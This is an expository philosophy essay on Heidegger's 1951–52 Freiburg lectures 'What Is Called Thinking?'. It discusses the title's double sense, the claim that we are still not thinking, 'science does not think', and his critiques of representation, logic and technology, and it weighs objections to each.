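# Heidegger's "What Is Called Thinking?" and the claim that we are still not thinking

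## The 1951–52 lectures and the question in their title

*What Is Called Thinking?* (*Was heißt Denken?*) is a course of lectures that the German philosopher Martin Heidegger (1889–1976) gave at the University of Freiburg in the winter of 1951–52 and the summer of 1952. Its best-known claim is that we are still not thinking. "Thinking" ordinarily includes having opinions, forming ideas and working things out, but Heidegger reserves the word for a response to something that calls for thought, above all to being, his word for what it is for anything to be at all. The political theorist Hannah Arendt, once his student, judged the book as important for understanding him as his major early work, *Being and Time*, in a remark reproduced on The Great Thinkers' page *What Is Called Thinking?*. Later writers have applied its claims to disputes over whether machines can think.

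### Heidegger in 1951

Heidegger was sixty-two when the course began and had been famous for a quarter of a century. *Being and Time* came out in 1927, and a year later he took the Freiburg chair that his teacher Edmund Husserl had held. In the spring of 1933, shortly after Hitler took power, the university elected him rector and he joined the Nazi Party. As rector he was responsible for bringing the university into line with the party's aims. He resigned after a year but remained a party member until the regime fell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger* describes his antisemitism as well documented, and scholars still dispute what his Nazism and antisemitism mean for his philosophy.

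Accounts of how long Heidegger was away from teaching differ, mostly because they start from different events. The online chronology *Enframing Heidegger* dates each one. Heidegger lectured on Heraclitus in the summer of 1944, and that November the Nazi regime drafted him into the people's militia. The French Military Government barred him from teaching on 5 October 1945, as a first step in its investigation, and confirmed the decision the following March. It lifted the ban in September 1949. The university gave him back a teaching position for the winter semester of 1950–51, and the government of Baden made him professor emeritus on 26 September 1951, his birthday. Within weeks he began the lectures that form the first part of *What Is Called Thinking?*

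The ban therefore lasted just under four years. Richardson (1963), in *What e-vokes thought?*, writes of five years of enforced retirement, which fits the period from 1945 to the reinstatement of 1950. J. Glenn Gray, who introduced and co-translated the English edition of *What Is Called Thinking?* (1968), counts from 1944, the last year Heidegger had lectured. Gray also calls these the last lectures before Heidegger's formal retirement, which cannot be quite right if he became emeritus that September. They were not his first post-war teaching either, since *University of Freiburg, Heidegger as Professor Emeritus*, a list of his classes after the war, puts a private seminar on Aristotle's *Physics* before them. Richardson's description is the safest: this was Heidegger's first lecture course after the war, and it came about seven years after his previous one.

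### The text and its route

The book has two parts, ten lectures from the winter and eleven from the summer. Max Niemeyer published the German text in 1954, and Harper & Row published the English translation by Fred D. Wieck and Gray in 1968. The course is volume 8 of the German collected works, the *Gesamtausgabe*. According to *Enframing Heidegger*, Heidegger read the final lecture after the summer semester had ended, at a colloquium on dialectic in the village of Muggenbrunn on 15 September 1952.

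Heidegger did not revise the lectures for print, so they still contain the recaps he gave in class. Because the lectures were a week apart, he kept returning to what he had told the students the time before, rephrasing it and answering their questions. The German edition collected these passages at the back of each part. At Heidegger's wish, the English translators placed them with the relevant lectures, under the heading "Summary and Transition". Readers of the English book therefore meet many of the main claims several times, usually in different words.

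The course runs backwards through the history of philosophy. In the winter Heidegger mainly engages with Friedrich Nietzsche, whom he treats as the thinker with whom Western metaphysics ends. In the summer he sets out his own conception of thinking, chiefly, as Richardson notes, in dialogue with the Greeks before Socrates, and he finishes with a long attempt to translate one saying of Parmenides, who wrote in the early fifth century BC. Nietzsche's doctrines barely appear in the second half. Heidegger explains the jump near the end of Part One (pages 106–107), where he argues that Nietzsche's two central doctrines, the superman and the eternal recurrence of the same, both rest on a relation between human beings and being. He thinks nobody has yet thought about where that relation comes from, though Parmenides and Heraclitus put it into words at the start of Western philosophy, so he goes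 back to them.

### Being and the things that are

None of this makes much sense without the concept of being, which the translators capitalize. Braver (2024), in *Heidegger on Thinking*, uses the example of a hammer to explain Heidegger's early work. Someone building a bookshelf uses a hammer to drive in a nail. The hammer, the nail, the shelf and the builder are all things that are, which Heidegger calls beings or entities. One can weigh the hammer, price it, or find out what its head is made of. But the hammer's being is what it is for it to be a hammer, namely to be there as something for driving nails, among boards and half-finished shelves, for someone who wants a place to put books. Its being is not another component that one could find by taking the hammer apart. The builder shows that he understands it by using the hammer appropriately, even if he has never thought about it.

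Heidegger's lifelong question was what "being" means in this sense, and he complained that the philosophical tradition kept answering with some further entity or some property of entities. The distinction is harder to hold on to than it seems from the hammer example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some interpreters take being to be simply the intelligibility of things, while others object that Heidegger also believed that some things exist independently of us, whether or not anyone can make sense of them. Heidegger himself called the distinction "completely obscure" in its essence, in lectures of 1929–30 quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Martin Heidegger*.

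In the 1951–52 lectures, Heidegger holds that philosophers since the Greeks have understood being as presence, as a thing's being there now, for so long that the interpretation seems self-evident (p. 102). He also thinks being is both the most obvious matter there is and the hardest to notice. Part One ends with a comparison he borrows from Aristotle: the mind relates to what is by nature most apparent as bats' eyes relate to daylight (p. 110).

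### The two meanings of the title

Part Two begins from the two ways the German title, *Was heißt Denken?*, can be read. The verb *heißen* usually means to have a name or to mean something. *Was heißt das?* is the ordinary German for "What does that mean?", so the title would normally be read as a question about the meaning of the word "thinking". *Heißen* also has an older use, to bid someone to do something. In that sense, the title means "What bids us think?"

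English "call" conveys part of this, since we call a child by a name and also call on someone to act. To convey both senses, the translators often print the question as both "what is called thinking" and "what does call for thinking". Richardson's version of the title, "What E-vokes Thought?", keeps only the sense of bidding. Some of the wordplay is still lost in translation. The English book opens, on page 3, by telling students that people find out what thinking means by attempting it themselves. The German sentence, in the Reclam edition of Heidegger's *Was heißt Denken?* (2015), already contains *heißt*, and its verb is *gelangen*, to arrive somewhere. It says that we get into what is called thinking by thinking ourselves, so it describes entering an activity rather than learning what that activity consists in.

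Heidegger illustrates the familiar sense with questions such as what to call a village on a hill, or a newborn child (p. 116). His example of the other sense, on the next page, comes from the Gospel of Matthew, where Jesus sees a crowd and calls on those around him to cross to the other shore. The Greek verb is related to a word for "path", and Heidegger concludes that to call someone in this sense is to set them on a way. On page 118 he adds that even "command" once had less to do with giving orders than with entrusting something to someone's care. He then argues that this second sense of "call" is the basic one and that naming derives from it. On his account, Freiburg has its name because people once called it that, and to call a thing by a name is already to summon it into speech (pp. 120 and 123).

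Heidegger anticipates the objection that he has forced a strange meaning on an innocent question by playing with a verb. He replies that language plays with us, because our speech drifts toward the most obvious meaning of a word and we then treat that meaning as the standard by which any other use looks eccentric. This is a fair point about habit, and it explains why the second sense is easy to miss, but it does little to show that the older sense is the truer one. Heidegger also raises the worry that philosophy cannot rest on facts about the history of words, and on page 132 he declines to resolve it, remarking only that the course will throw light on it indirectly. At most, the etymology introduces a question that a German speaker might never have thought to ask. It cannot establish whether anything does call on us to think.

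### Four questions in one

On pages 113 and 114 Heidegger divides the title into four questions:

1. What do we name with the words "thought" and "thinking"?
2. How has the tradition conceived of thinking over two and a half thousand years, and why does its doctrine of thinking go by the name of logic?
3. What do we need in order to think well?
4. What calls on us, or commands us, to think?

Heidegger insists that the decisive question is what commands us to think, and that the other three depend on it. Most readers would ask it last, if at all, after settling what the word "thinking" refers to, looking up the best existing theory, and asking how to think properly. Heidegger admits on page 114 that his claim will at first be a mere assertion. Over the following pages he offers roughly three considerations in its support.

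The first concerns the position of the person asking. If we treat thinking as a topic for research, it becomes a process that occurs in human beings, and the fact that human beings perform it is treated as irrelevant, because the laws of thought hold no matter who is reasoning (p. 115). Someone who asks what calls on *us* to think cannot be detached in this way, because the askers are among the things in question (p. 116).

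If thinking is a response, what it is depends partly on what it responds to. Someone could study the grammar and tone of a reply to a letter and still not understand it as a reply without knowing what question it answers. In the same way, Heidegger claims, the call to think determines what the word "think" means (p. 132), so an account that starts from the word or from logic skips what gives the word its meaning. He also claims that what calls on us to think does so because it needs to be thought about, and that it gives us itself as the matter for thought (p. 121). He names this the "most thought-provoking", meaning what always remains to be thought about before all else.

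Finally, Heidegger tries to show that asking what calls us to think leads back to the other questions. Nobody can ask this without wondering what the word "think" names, so the question about naming returns, now with a reason for asking it (p. 127). He does not connect the question about what good thinking requires to an answer until page 231, near the end. The answer, which he draws from the Greek of Parmenides, is that nobody knows what thinking requires until he is capable of what Parmenides' words for it describe. The same pages discuss Parmenides' phrase *eon emmenai*, about the being of what is. Heidegger says we must finally translate it "into Greek" (p. 232), meaning that we must learn to hear it as a Greek would have.

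The middle consideration matters most, but it will not persuade someone who regards thinking as a capacity that people simply have, like eyesight. Such a person will see no need for a caller and no problem with starting from the word. Heidegger asks his students to start from the call and see where that leads, but he does not refute the opposing view in these pages. He also distinguishes a question's importance from its place in the discussion, since what is first by nature "need not stand at the beginning" (p. 122). The question about the call is the least familiar of the four, so he spends the opening lecture of Part Two getting his audience used to hearing it.

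### Why the course does not begin with a definition

Heidegger refuses to open the lectures by defining thinking, and he gives his reason on page 21. He says we shall never learn what swimming is, or what it calls for, by reading a treatise on it: "Only the leap into the river tells us what is called swimming." Likewise, nobody can answer the question of the title by defining the concept of thinking and then spelling out what the definition contains. Anyone who does this makes thinking an object and stands outside it. He credits Kant and then Hegel with seeing that such reflection is fruitless and with trying to reflect their way out of it.

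Heidegger chose the leap in this comparison deliberately. He had already told the students that steady progress leads from one thing to the next while everything stays alike, whereas a leap lands us abruptly where everything is different (p. 12). A definition is steady progress in this sense, because it explains an unfamiliar word through familiar ones. If thinking in his sense really is unfamiliar to us, any definition he gave would be built from the notions of thinking we already have and would confirm them. Gray makes the same point more bluntly in his introduction, where he compares defining thinking for someone else to describing colours to the blind.

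As an argument about skills this is sound, since no number of facts about swimming amounts to knowing how to swim. But a treatise on swimming can still help a beginner tell which of the people in the river are swimming and which are drowning. The comparison is weakest on this point, because a bad swimmer finds out at once, while a person who only believes that he is thinking gets no such prompt correction. Heidegger himself warns on page 5 that years of studying philosophy can produce this stubborn illusion. Without a definition, his students needed some other way to tell whether they had made the leap or only believed they had, and the only one he could offer them was to go on with the course.

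## Why Heidegger says that we are still not thinking

On page 4 Heidegger asks what is most thought-provoking and answers: "Most thought-provoking is that we are still not thinking". He adds that this is so even though the state of the world gives us more and more to think about.

### The wording of the claim

The German sentence, *Das Bedenklichste ist, daß wir noch nicht denken*, is harsher than its English translation. *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI* (Thomson, 2025) lists the ordinary meanings of *bedenklich* as questionable, worrisome, serious, alarming, grave and disturbing. A doctor who calls a patient's condition *bedenklich* is worried about the patient. Heidegger uses nearly this example on page 28, but the translation has him call a gravely ill person's condition "thought-provoking", a word an English-speaking doctor would not use for it.

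A German audience in 1951 would therefore have expected a familiar complaint, in which the speaker names the most alarming thing about alarming times. Heidegger says it is that we are not thinking. A listener may then notice the verb *denken* ("to think") inside *bedenklich* and hear the adjective again, as a word for what calls for thinking. Thomson complains that the translation "thought-provoking" reveals this second meaning too early. On his reading, Heidegger wants his listeners to feel the alarm and then to step back, at least briefly, from the demand to act on it. In the translators' defence, "alarming" would have conveyed the worry but lost the link to *denken*.

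### From neglect to withdrawal

The claim that we are still not thinking is plainly false in the ordinary sense of "thinking", and human beings have long been defined as the animals that reason. Heidegger grants that thinking is possible for us but denies that this makes us capable of it (p. 3). He says that we are capable only of what we incline toward, and that we incline only toward something that inclines toward us in turn. For example, someone with excellent hearing may never care for music, and better hearing would not change that. A gift for thinking does not guarantee that we are capable of it (p. 17), and neither does an interest in philosophy, because people can find a thing interesting one moment and be indifferent to it the next (p. 5).

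The obvious retort is that the world of 1951 lacked action and already had too many conferences. Heidegger replies that for centuries people may have acted too much and thought too little (p. 4). Most lecturers would have stopped there and told the audience to think more, but he goes on to reject neglect as the main explanation. His argument on page 6 has roughly these steps:

1. If we fail to think only because we neglect to, the failure is a delay that people could put right by suitable measures.
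2. A passing and curable condition could not be the most thought-provoking matter of all.
3. Our not thinking is the most thought-provoking matter of all.
4. So neglect is not the whole explanation. What must be thought about has itself turned away from us.

The third step is the claim he set out to explain, and he has not yet supported it. Even if we grant him the rest, the second half of the conclusion does not follow, because the failure might have an incurable cause in us, such as a limit of the human mind. Heidegger acknowledges on page 7 that a sober listener must call everything so far "an unbroken chain of hollow assertions", and he advises the students to keep up that resistance as long as they can.

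Heidegger calls this turning away "withdrawal". He says that what must be thought about has kept itself turned away since the beginning, even while people were thinking the most profound thoughts, so the withdrawal has no date (p. 7). We can still know of it, he argues, because withdrawing is not nothing, and what withdraws may concern us more than anything we can see or touch (p. 9). A guest who walks out in the middle of dinner can occupy the others more than anyone still at the table. Similarly, he thinks, what withdraws pulls us along after it, and in following it we point toward it. He even makes this pointing the essential nature of human beings, and quotes a line by the poet Friedrich Hölderlin in which we are a sign that nobody reads (p. 10).

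Heidegger's model is Socrates, who he says placed himself in the draft of what withdraws and stayed there all his life. In Heidegger's view, this is why Socrates wrote nothing, whereas the great thinkers after him wrote, like people running for shelter from a strong wind (p. 17). Heidegger calls him the purest thinker of the West, though not necessarily the greatest (p. 26). He also says that anyone who is properly drawing toward what withdraws *is* thinking, however far away it remains (p. 17), which is hard to reconcile with a flat statement that nobody thinks.

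### What "still not" means

When Heidegger says that we are "still not thinking," the words "still not" suggest that we are already on the way to thinking, presumably from a great distance. He does not say that we are no longer thinking or that we are not thinking at all (p. 30). One can truthfully say that the sun has still not come up both at midnight and at first light (p. 35), but at first light the sunrise has already begun.

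Heidegger imagines someone objecting that the two cases differ only by a number of hours, since the sunrise is certain. He replies that for science since Copernicus there are no sunrises, and that people waiting for the sun never relied on scientific proof anyway. This reply is weak because astronomers can predict to the minute when the sun will appear over Freiburg. The comparison depends only on his other point, that we do not know whether what we are waiting for in thinking will come to us at all. If that is right, we cannot tell from the words "still not" whether we are at midnight or close to dawn.

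For the same reason, Heidegger refuses to call the claim pessimistic or optimistic, or to waver between the two (pp. 31 and 36). He knew that it seemed to resemble popular writing about decline. Oswald Spengler's *The Decline of the West* had been famous for a generation, and Heidegger found the newer books about decay and lost centres tiresome (p. 29). Such books judge the value of the age (p. 38), whereas he says he wants to draw attention to what there is to think about. That includes joyful and beautiful things as much as threatening ones, and the joyful and beautiful may even give us more to think about (p. 31). The English word conveys this better than the German one.

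Heidegger held to this position in a 1969 television interview for his eightieth birthday, published as Heidegger and Wisser (1996), *Entrevista concedida por Martin Heidegger ao Professor Richard Wisser*. When the interviewer speaks of a history of being's decline, Heidegger corrects the phrase, saying he means only that being has withdrawn more and more since it showed itself to the Greeks. "More and more" still sounds like a decline, and it fits awkwardly with the lecture's claim that the turning away goes back to the beginning.

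Heidegger counts himself among those who are not thinking, "me first of all" (p. 14). This agrees with his claim on the next page that a teacher is ahead of the apprentices only in having far more to learn. But if he is not thinking either, it is hard to explain how he can tell what is missing. People who say before dawn that the sun has still not risen have seen it rise on other days. Heidegger has ruled out saying that we are "no longer" thinking, so he cannot appeal to a time when we were, and he has to rely on the pull of what withdraws.

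### "Science does not think"

The most quoted sentence of the course is Heidegger's claim on page 8 that science does not think, which he himself calls shocking. By science he means *Wissenschaft*, which includes history and the study of literature as well as physics. He adds that science *cannot* think, whereas the rest of us are only not thinking yet. He calls this inability science's good fortune, because it assures science of its own course. For example, a physicist who had to settle what time is before using a clock would never run an experiment.

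Heidegger gives the supporting argument on pages 32 and 33. Historians can study a period from every side without finding out, by historical research, what history is. They may learn from archives what people in 1800 believed history to be, but not whether those people were right. Mathematicians likewise cannot show by mathematical means, and ultimately by formulae, what mathematics is. A proof derives another mathematical truth from axioms and definitions, and "Mathematics is a creation of the human mind" cannot be proved this way. In the 1969 interview Heidegger gave physics as his example. Physicists work with space, time and motion, but physics cannot decide what these are, and nobody can use its methods to say what physics is. He called the sentence an observation about the structure of science and said it was not a reproach.

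People who quote Heidegger's claim that science does not think tend to leave out two qualifications. He says that the sciences have "infinitely more knowledge than thinking does" (p. 33), and that thinking has no grounds for arrogance, because it is in a position to think about what history or nature is but is still not capable of it. In Part Two, he restates the claim, saying that science does not think "in the sense in which thinkers think", and adds that this does not permit thinkers to ignore the sciences and make things up (p. 134). This version would have shocked hardly anyone. Gray suspects in his introduction that the shock of the original was part of the teaching.

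### Why there is a leap and no bridge

Heidegger also says that no bridge leads from the sciences to thinking, "only the leap" (p. 8). Part of his reason is historical. The sciences came out of philosophy by parting from it, and they cannot return by their own power as sciences (p. 18). The other part follows from the example of mathematics. A bridge would have to lead from inside a science to an account of what that science is, using only steps that the science's methods permit. But each such step only produces another result inside the science. Giribet (2022), in *Acerca de la frase de Heidegger "La ciencia no piensa"*, quotes a version of the passage in which Heidegger says that what the leap opens up can never be demonstrated, if demonstrating means deriving propositions from suitable premises.

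Heidegger says that the leap lands us on the soil on which we already live and die (p. 41), and near the end of the course he describes it as the leap "of a single vision" (p. 232). It is like suddenly noticing the typeface of a novel we are absorbed in. The typeface was in view on every page, but we would never have noticed it by reading on for the plot.

The history of physics gives some reason to doubt that science and thinking are so cleanly separated. In 1905, a puzzle about magnets and moving conductors led Albert Einstein to ask what it means for two distant events to happen at the same time. He started from a physicist's difficulty and ended by revising a concept that physicists had taken for granted, which looks much like crossing a bridge from science to thinking. Parrini (2009) argues from such cases in *Science as Thinking Reason* that science thinks too. He can cite Heidegger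 in support, because in *Being and Time* Heidegger measures the level of a science by how far it is capable of a crisis in its basic concepts.

Heidegger had already answered this in an essay on art from the 1930s, which Parrini quotes, where he wrote that a science which gets beyond exactness to truth is philosophy. Parrini finds it ironic that science, on this view, becomes something else just when it is at its best. *Heidegger's Concept of Science* (2024) reports that Heidegger often classes Galileo, Newton and Einstein as philosophers. The book uses "science" more broadly, because Heidegger regarded what he called philosophy as a structural part of mature research. It follows Thomson in reading "science does not think" as a provocative way of distinguishing research that relies on basic assumptions from reflection on those assumptions. Critics reply that this leaves scientists with the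 routine work.

Heidegger could also say that Einstein settled how to establish that two events are simultaneous, while he himself was asking in what way anything is in time, and whether time can be said to be at all. This distinguishes the two questions, but it does not show that the first cannot lead to the second, since Einstein's question plainly made Heidegger's more pressing.

### The charge of circularity

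If Heidegger counts every fundamental question a scientist asks as philosophy, nothing could show that science thinks. Giribet says the sentence "science does not think" defines "thinking" and "science" in terms of each other, and that Heidegger defines science mostly by what it cannot do. Giribet does not think this makes the sentence trivial, but he admits that it is hard to tell whether "no science can study itself by its own methods" is a truism or a discovery.

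Heidegger's best reply is to drop the disputed word "thinking" and claim only that no science can settle by its own methods what its field is. One can look for counterexamples to that claim. According to Giribet, the physicist Werner Heisenberg offered Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem as one in letters to Heidegger from around 1953. Gödel had found a way to code statements about proofs as statements about numbers, so that arithmetic could express claims about what can be proved in arithmetic. He used it to show that if a consistent system of axioms includes basic arithmetic, and a mechanical procedure can list its axioms, then some arithmetical statement can be neither proved nor disproved in that system.

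Gödel's theorem is a mathematical result about mathematics. It refutes a broad version of the claim, which Giribet quotes from elsewhere in Heidegger's work, that we can't use a science's own methods to say anything about that science. It doesn't refute the narrower version in the 1951 lectures, because mathematicians who all accept the theorem still disagree about whether numbers exist independently of us.

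So there is a substantive claim here, and it is probably true, but many philosophers would accept it without having read Heidegger. The further claim, that asking what mathematics is counts as thinking and proving theorems does not, still needs support. Gilabert (2022), in *Fundamentum Scientiae*, derives it from Heidegger's own premises: science studies the things that are and leaves being aside, while thinking is concerned with being. Giribet considers much the same explanation and calls it puerile, though he allows that one can argue for it. The conclusion does follow from the premises, but the argument gives no reason to accept it to anyone who does not already believe that thinking is concerned with being.

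In *We do not know what thinking is*, Farred tries to reverse Heidegger's position by asking whether climate scientists and geologists are now the ones raising the question of being. These scientists certainly ask how human beings live in the world and affect it. But Heidegger would count these as questions about things that are, rather than about being itself, so the reversal works only if "being" has a looser meaning than he gave it.

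By Heidegger's definition, philosophers fail to think as easily as chemists do, so at least it does not favor his own profession. In the 1969 interview, he separated thinking from philosophy altogether, equating philosophy with metaphysics.

Some readers interpret the sentence politically. Giribet connects it with Heidegger's long-running criticism of the structure of the university, including the rectoral address of 1933, which tied science to the spiritual mission of the German people. One defender cited by Giribet argues that Heidegger cannot have meant to be hostile, because many scientists were in the audience in 1951. This is weak evidence, since lecturers sometimes insult their audiences. Heidegger's own statement that he speaks for the sciences and not against them (p. 14) is stronger evidence.

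The complaint also predated the rectorate and outlasted it. When the 1969 interviewer asked about university reform, Heidegger read out a passage from his 1929 inaugural lecture, in which he had said that the sciences have lost their roots in their essential ground. *Heidegger's Concept of Science* finds no apparent connection between his critique and Nazism, and therefore calls for an examination of why he took the Nazi movement for a vehicle of academic reform. This history matters for who decides what the sciences are for, once a rector has told scientists that their own methods cannot decide it, but it doesn't affect whether a theorem can tell us what mathematics is.

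### Whether withdrawal explains anything

A modest version of Heidegger's idea of withdrawal does explain something, and a reader can check it against examples. The being of a hammer is not one of its parts, and someone who searches the archives for what history is will find only more events. What makes a whole field of things intelligible does not appear as another thing in that field. This would explain why the sciences miss it and why working harder in the same way does not help.

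Heidegger holds that what must be thought about turned away from us before anyone could have neglected it, and that it has eluded philosophers too. This explanation of why we are still not thinking comes close to restating the claim. He can point to two pieces of evidence that it has withdrawn: we are still not thinking, and we feel drawn after something. But people can feel drawn after something when nothing is there, as when someone is sure there is a word for what they mean and there isn't one.

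If we are still not thinking because we neglect to, more effort should bring more thinking. Heidegger gives this explanation less weight than his claim that what is most thought-provoking withdraws from us, which is compatible with any outcome. On page 25 he tells his students that whether they will ever reach what is most thought-provoking is "altogether out of the hands" of those who practise thinking. Even if they had worked at it for the rest of their lives, neither success nor failure would have been evidence against his claim.

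## How thinking differs from representation and calculation

Heidegger repeatedly tells his students that they are still not thinking, and in the fourth lecture he explains that they are forming representations instead. A representation (*Vorstellung*, usually "idea" in the English edition) is an idea by which a subject sets an object before itself. He holds that philosophers have long taken thinking to be the forming of representations, and that our own thinking still draws on that tradition (p. 45).

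### Ideas in the head

On the usual view, to judge is to form a correct idea of something. Someone who says that a tree is blossoming has to keep their idea directed at the tree, and the idea is correct if it conforms to what is there (p. 38). If they mistake late snow on the branches for blossom, their idea is still about the tree but is incorrect. Heidegger does not dispute this. He says that people have long equated truth with this kind of correctness, and asks what forming an idea is.

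Most people would say that ideas are in the head, in consciousness or in the soul (p. 39). If these ideas are all we ever have, we cannot step outside them to check whether anything corresponds to them. Heidegger quotes the nineteenth-century philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer, who wrote that "the world is my idea" and that its existence hangs by the single thread of individual consciousness (pp. 39–40).

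### The tree in bloom

Heidegger responds by asking his students to imagine standing in front of a tree in bloom (p. 41). The tree stands before us and we stand before it, and this meeting is not one of the ideas "buzzing about in our heads". He is punning on the German verb *vorstellen*, which means both to form an idea of something and to introduce someone, so the tree and we introduce ourselves to each other. The translators wrote that the tree "faces" us, which loses the double meaning.

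Heidegger then grants that instruments can pick up the brain currents of a person looking at the tree, make them audible and draw them as curves (p. 42). But he asks what meanwhile becomes of the tree, the meadow and the person, who may die tomorrow and who once came to meet us. On the next page he asks whether the earth is in our head or whether we stand on the earth.

Heidegger does not claim that brains have nothing to do with seeing trees. Carrigan (2013) reads the passage as an objection to starting from an abstraction, when in daily life we live and die face to face with things. That seems right. Neuroscientists can answer the causal question of how a brain makes it possible to see a tree. But seeing a tree is also a meeting between a person and the tree, and a recording of brain currents describes only events in the person. Similarly, a record of the muscle tension in a man's arm might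 explain how he managed a handshake, but it would leave out the person whose hand he shook.

A naturalist, someone who thinks the natural sciences can in principle explain whatever happens, can accept this. Any scientific account of seeing a tree begins with the tree, whose petals reflect light into the eye, so explaining perception does not require denying that the tree is there. Heidegger is opposing someone who makes a stronger claim, that what we see is "in reality a void, thinly sprinkled with electric charges" (p. 43). The astronomer Arthur Eddington described his table in very similar words in 1928. He concluded from physics that only the table described this way was really there. The philosopher Susan Stebbing replied in 1937 that we learn what "solid" means from things like planks and tables, so physicists can tell us what solidity consists in, but they cannot discover that no plank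 is solid.

Heidegger replies by asking where the sciences get the authority to decide what is real (p. 43). This is a good question for Eddington, because no experiment in physics could show that only what physics describes is real. It has little force against the modest naturalist, who does not make that claim. Heidegger also warns against admitting that we stand before a tree and then adding that this is only the naive, pre-scientific view. But someone can hold that the tree is real and that it consists of particles, without calling the first belief naive.

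The passage leaves out hallucination. Philosophers locate ideas in the head partly because a person with a fever can seem to see a tree where there is none, and may be unable to tell the difference. Heidegger could say that such a person only seems to meet a tree. But then we need a way to tell real meetings from apparent ones, and it is hard to see how to do that without asking whether the person's idea is correct.

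### The last man and the spirit of revenge

Heidegger treats representation with more suspicion in the lectures on Nietzsche. Nietzsche's *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* describes the "last man", who has settled for comfort, announces that he has invented happiness, and blinks. Heidegger interprets the blinking as a way of forming ideas, in which people tacitly agree that only the surfaces of things count (pp. 74–75). He connects it with Nietzsche's remark that the spirit of revenge has occupied the best human reflection so far. Nietzsche defines revenge as "the will's revulsion against time and its 'It was'" (p. 93), meaning that the will resents being unable to change what has already happened.

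Heidegger argues that modern philosophers since Leibniz have understood being as will (p. 91). He suggests that representation sets upon everything it sets before itself (p. 84), as if to get hold of it. The past, however, is out of reach. Nietzsche's remedy is to will that everything recur eternally, so that nothing is permanently past. Heidegger calls this the supreme triumph of the metaphysics of the will (p. 104), which means that Nietzsche is still working within that metaphysics.

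Nietzsche was writing about resentment and punishment, and Heidegger concedes that the wording belongs to ethics and psychology (p. 89). It is Heidegger who extends the idea of revenge to representation in general. That may fit a surveyor who sees a forest only as timber, but a botanist who carefully draws a blossom is hardly taking revenge on it.

### Logic and one-track thinking

More than any other discipline, logic is supposed to be about thinking. Heidegger describes it as special knowledge about one special kind of thinking (p. 21). He calls modern symbolic logic "logistics" and considers it the most specialized of all specialized sciences. He complains that many people in English-speaking countries regard it as the only strict form of philosophy because its results are useful for building the technological world.

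The special kind of thinking states something about something. A statement joins a subject to a compatible predicate. Heidegger says that one can pronounce "The triangle is laughing" but cannot really say it (p. 155). This account describes Aristotle's logic better than the logic of 1951. Gottlob Frege had given up the division into subject and predicate in 1879, which allowed logicians to handle sentences such as "Every number is smaller than some other number". But Heidegger's main point does not depend on the older analysis. A logician can show that a conclusion follows from its premises without knowing what the things in the premises are, or why anyone should think about them.

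Heidegger uses "one-track thinking" to mean the habit of reducing everything to concepts with a single fixed meaning. He chose the word "track" because it suggests rails, and rails suggest technology (p. 26). His example is that students now say only "U" (*Uni* in German) instead of "university". He compares this to the word "movie" and says it is neither accidental nor harmless (p. 34). The example is weak evidence because abbreviation long predates modern technology. The Romans carved SPQR on their monuments, and medieval scribes abbreviated constantly.

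Heidegger has a better argument on page 71, where he says that thought needs many meanings as a fish needs the depths and currents of its water. Readers can interpret Plato's *Phaedrus* in very different ways, and this is not a defect that sharper definitions would fix. But an argument proves nothing if a key word changes its meaning halfway through. Fixed meanings let other people check a chain of reasoning, and Heidegger does not say how anyone could check thinking without them.

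### Technology and calculation

Heidegger regards one-track thinking as one way the essence of technology gains power over us. By this essence he means the way of understanding things that makes machines possible, rather than the machines. He says our age is the age of the machine because it is the technological age, and not the other way round (p. 24). People could install turbines and electric motors only once this way of understanding things prevailed.

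There is some support for Heidegger's view that a way of understanding things comes before machine technology. In the first century AD, Hero of Alexandria described a small sphere that spun by steam, but nobody built an industry on it. Historians can also explain this by cheap labour and poor metalworking, however, and machines do change how people understand things, as when some people come to measure distance in hours of driving. Heidegger doesn't argue in these pages that the influence runs in only one direction.

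The famous contrast between "calculative" and "meditative" thinking comes from a speech Heidegger gave in 1955, not from the lectures. He gave it in his home town of Messkirch in honour of the composer Conradin Kreutzer, and it appears in English in *Discourse on Thinking*. Calculative thinking plans and reckons with things to get results, while meditative thinking reflects on what they mean. Heidegger says that thinking can be calculative even when it uses neither numbers nor a calculating machine (p. 46). A family planning a holiday around school terms and train times is calculating in this sense. He had been using the idea since at least 1943, when he wrote in his *Postscript to "What Is Metaphysics?"* that calculation lets nothing appear except what is countable.

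In the speech, titled *Memorial Address* in the English edition, Heidegger calls it foolish to attack technology blindly and shortsighted to condemn it as the devil's work. He also warns against running down "a one-track course of ideas" (p. 53), so the contrast has roots in the lectures. But the speech is much more encouraging. Heidegger says that meditative thinking takes practice and even more delicate care than any other craft, but that anyone can follow its path within their own limits (p. 47). In 1952 he had said that nobody in the room would claim to be even remotely capable of thinking in its highest form (p. 146). He may have been kinder to townspeople at a commemoration than to students, but the difference is still a reason not to treat "meditative thinking" as another name for everything the lectures call thinking.

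### The cabinetmaker and the hand

The lectures compare thinking to a craft. An apprentice cabinetmaker has to practise with tools and learn the usual forms of furniture, but Heidegger says the apprentice must above all learn to respond to the different kinds of wood and to the "shapes slumbering within wood" (p. 14). For example, if a maker ignores the grain of an oak board, the finished door may warp, however good the drawing was. Without this relation to the wood, business concerns alone decide what the craftsman does, and Heidegger thinks that poetry and thinking are exposed to the same danger (p. 15). Braver describes the later Heidegger's idea of thinking similarly, as something we do with being and for it, in which we release thoughts rather than grasp concepts.

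Heidegger himself raises the objection that village cabinetmakers had machines by 1951 and that factory workers pushed the same button all day. He answers that he expects no return to a rustic idyll, and that while the cabinetmaker's hand is related to wood, nobody yet knows what the hand on the button is related to (pp. 23–24).

Heidegger says that apes have organs that can grasp but do not have hands, and that an "abyss of essence" separates the hand from paws, claws and fangs (p. 16). In his view, only a being who can speak, and therefore think, can have hands. Human hands also give and receive, carry, make signs, and fold together in prayer.

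Jacques Derrida, in *Heidegger's Hand (Geschlecht II)*, objects that the sentence about apes is dogmatic. Heidegger states what apes lack as if everyone knew it, and he neither cites zoologists nor explains why their findings would not matter. Derrida also doubts that a hand that gives can be clearly distinguished from an organ that only takes. Ape behaviour supports Derrida, since chimpanzees hold out an open hand to beg for food and touch hands to reassure one another. These gestures are close to what Heidegger reserves for the human hand when he says that it extends itself and finds a welcome in the hands of others.

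In Heidegger's defence, he was describing what hands are in a life with language, not their anatomy. People sign contracts and raise a hand to swear an oath, and no ape does that. He also knew of research on animals, having discussed experiments on bees at some length in his lectures of 1929–30. But his description establishes only a difference between human hands and those of apes, not an abyss. Babies point at things before they can speak, and it would be strange to conclude that they do not yet have hands.

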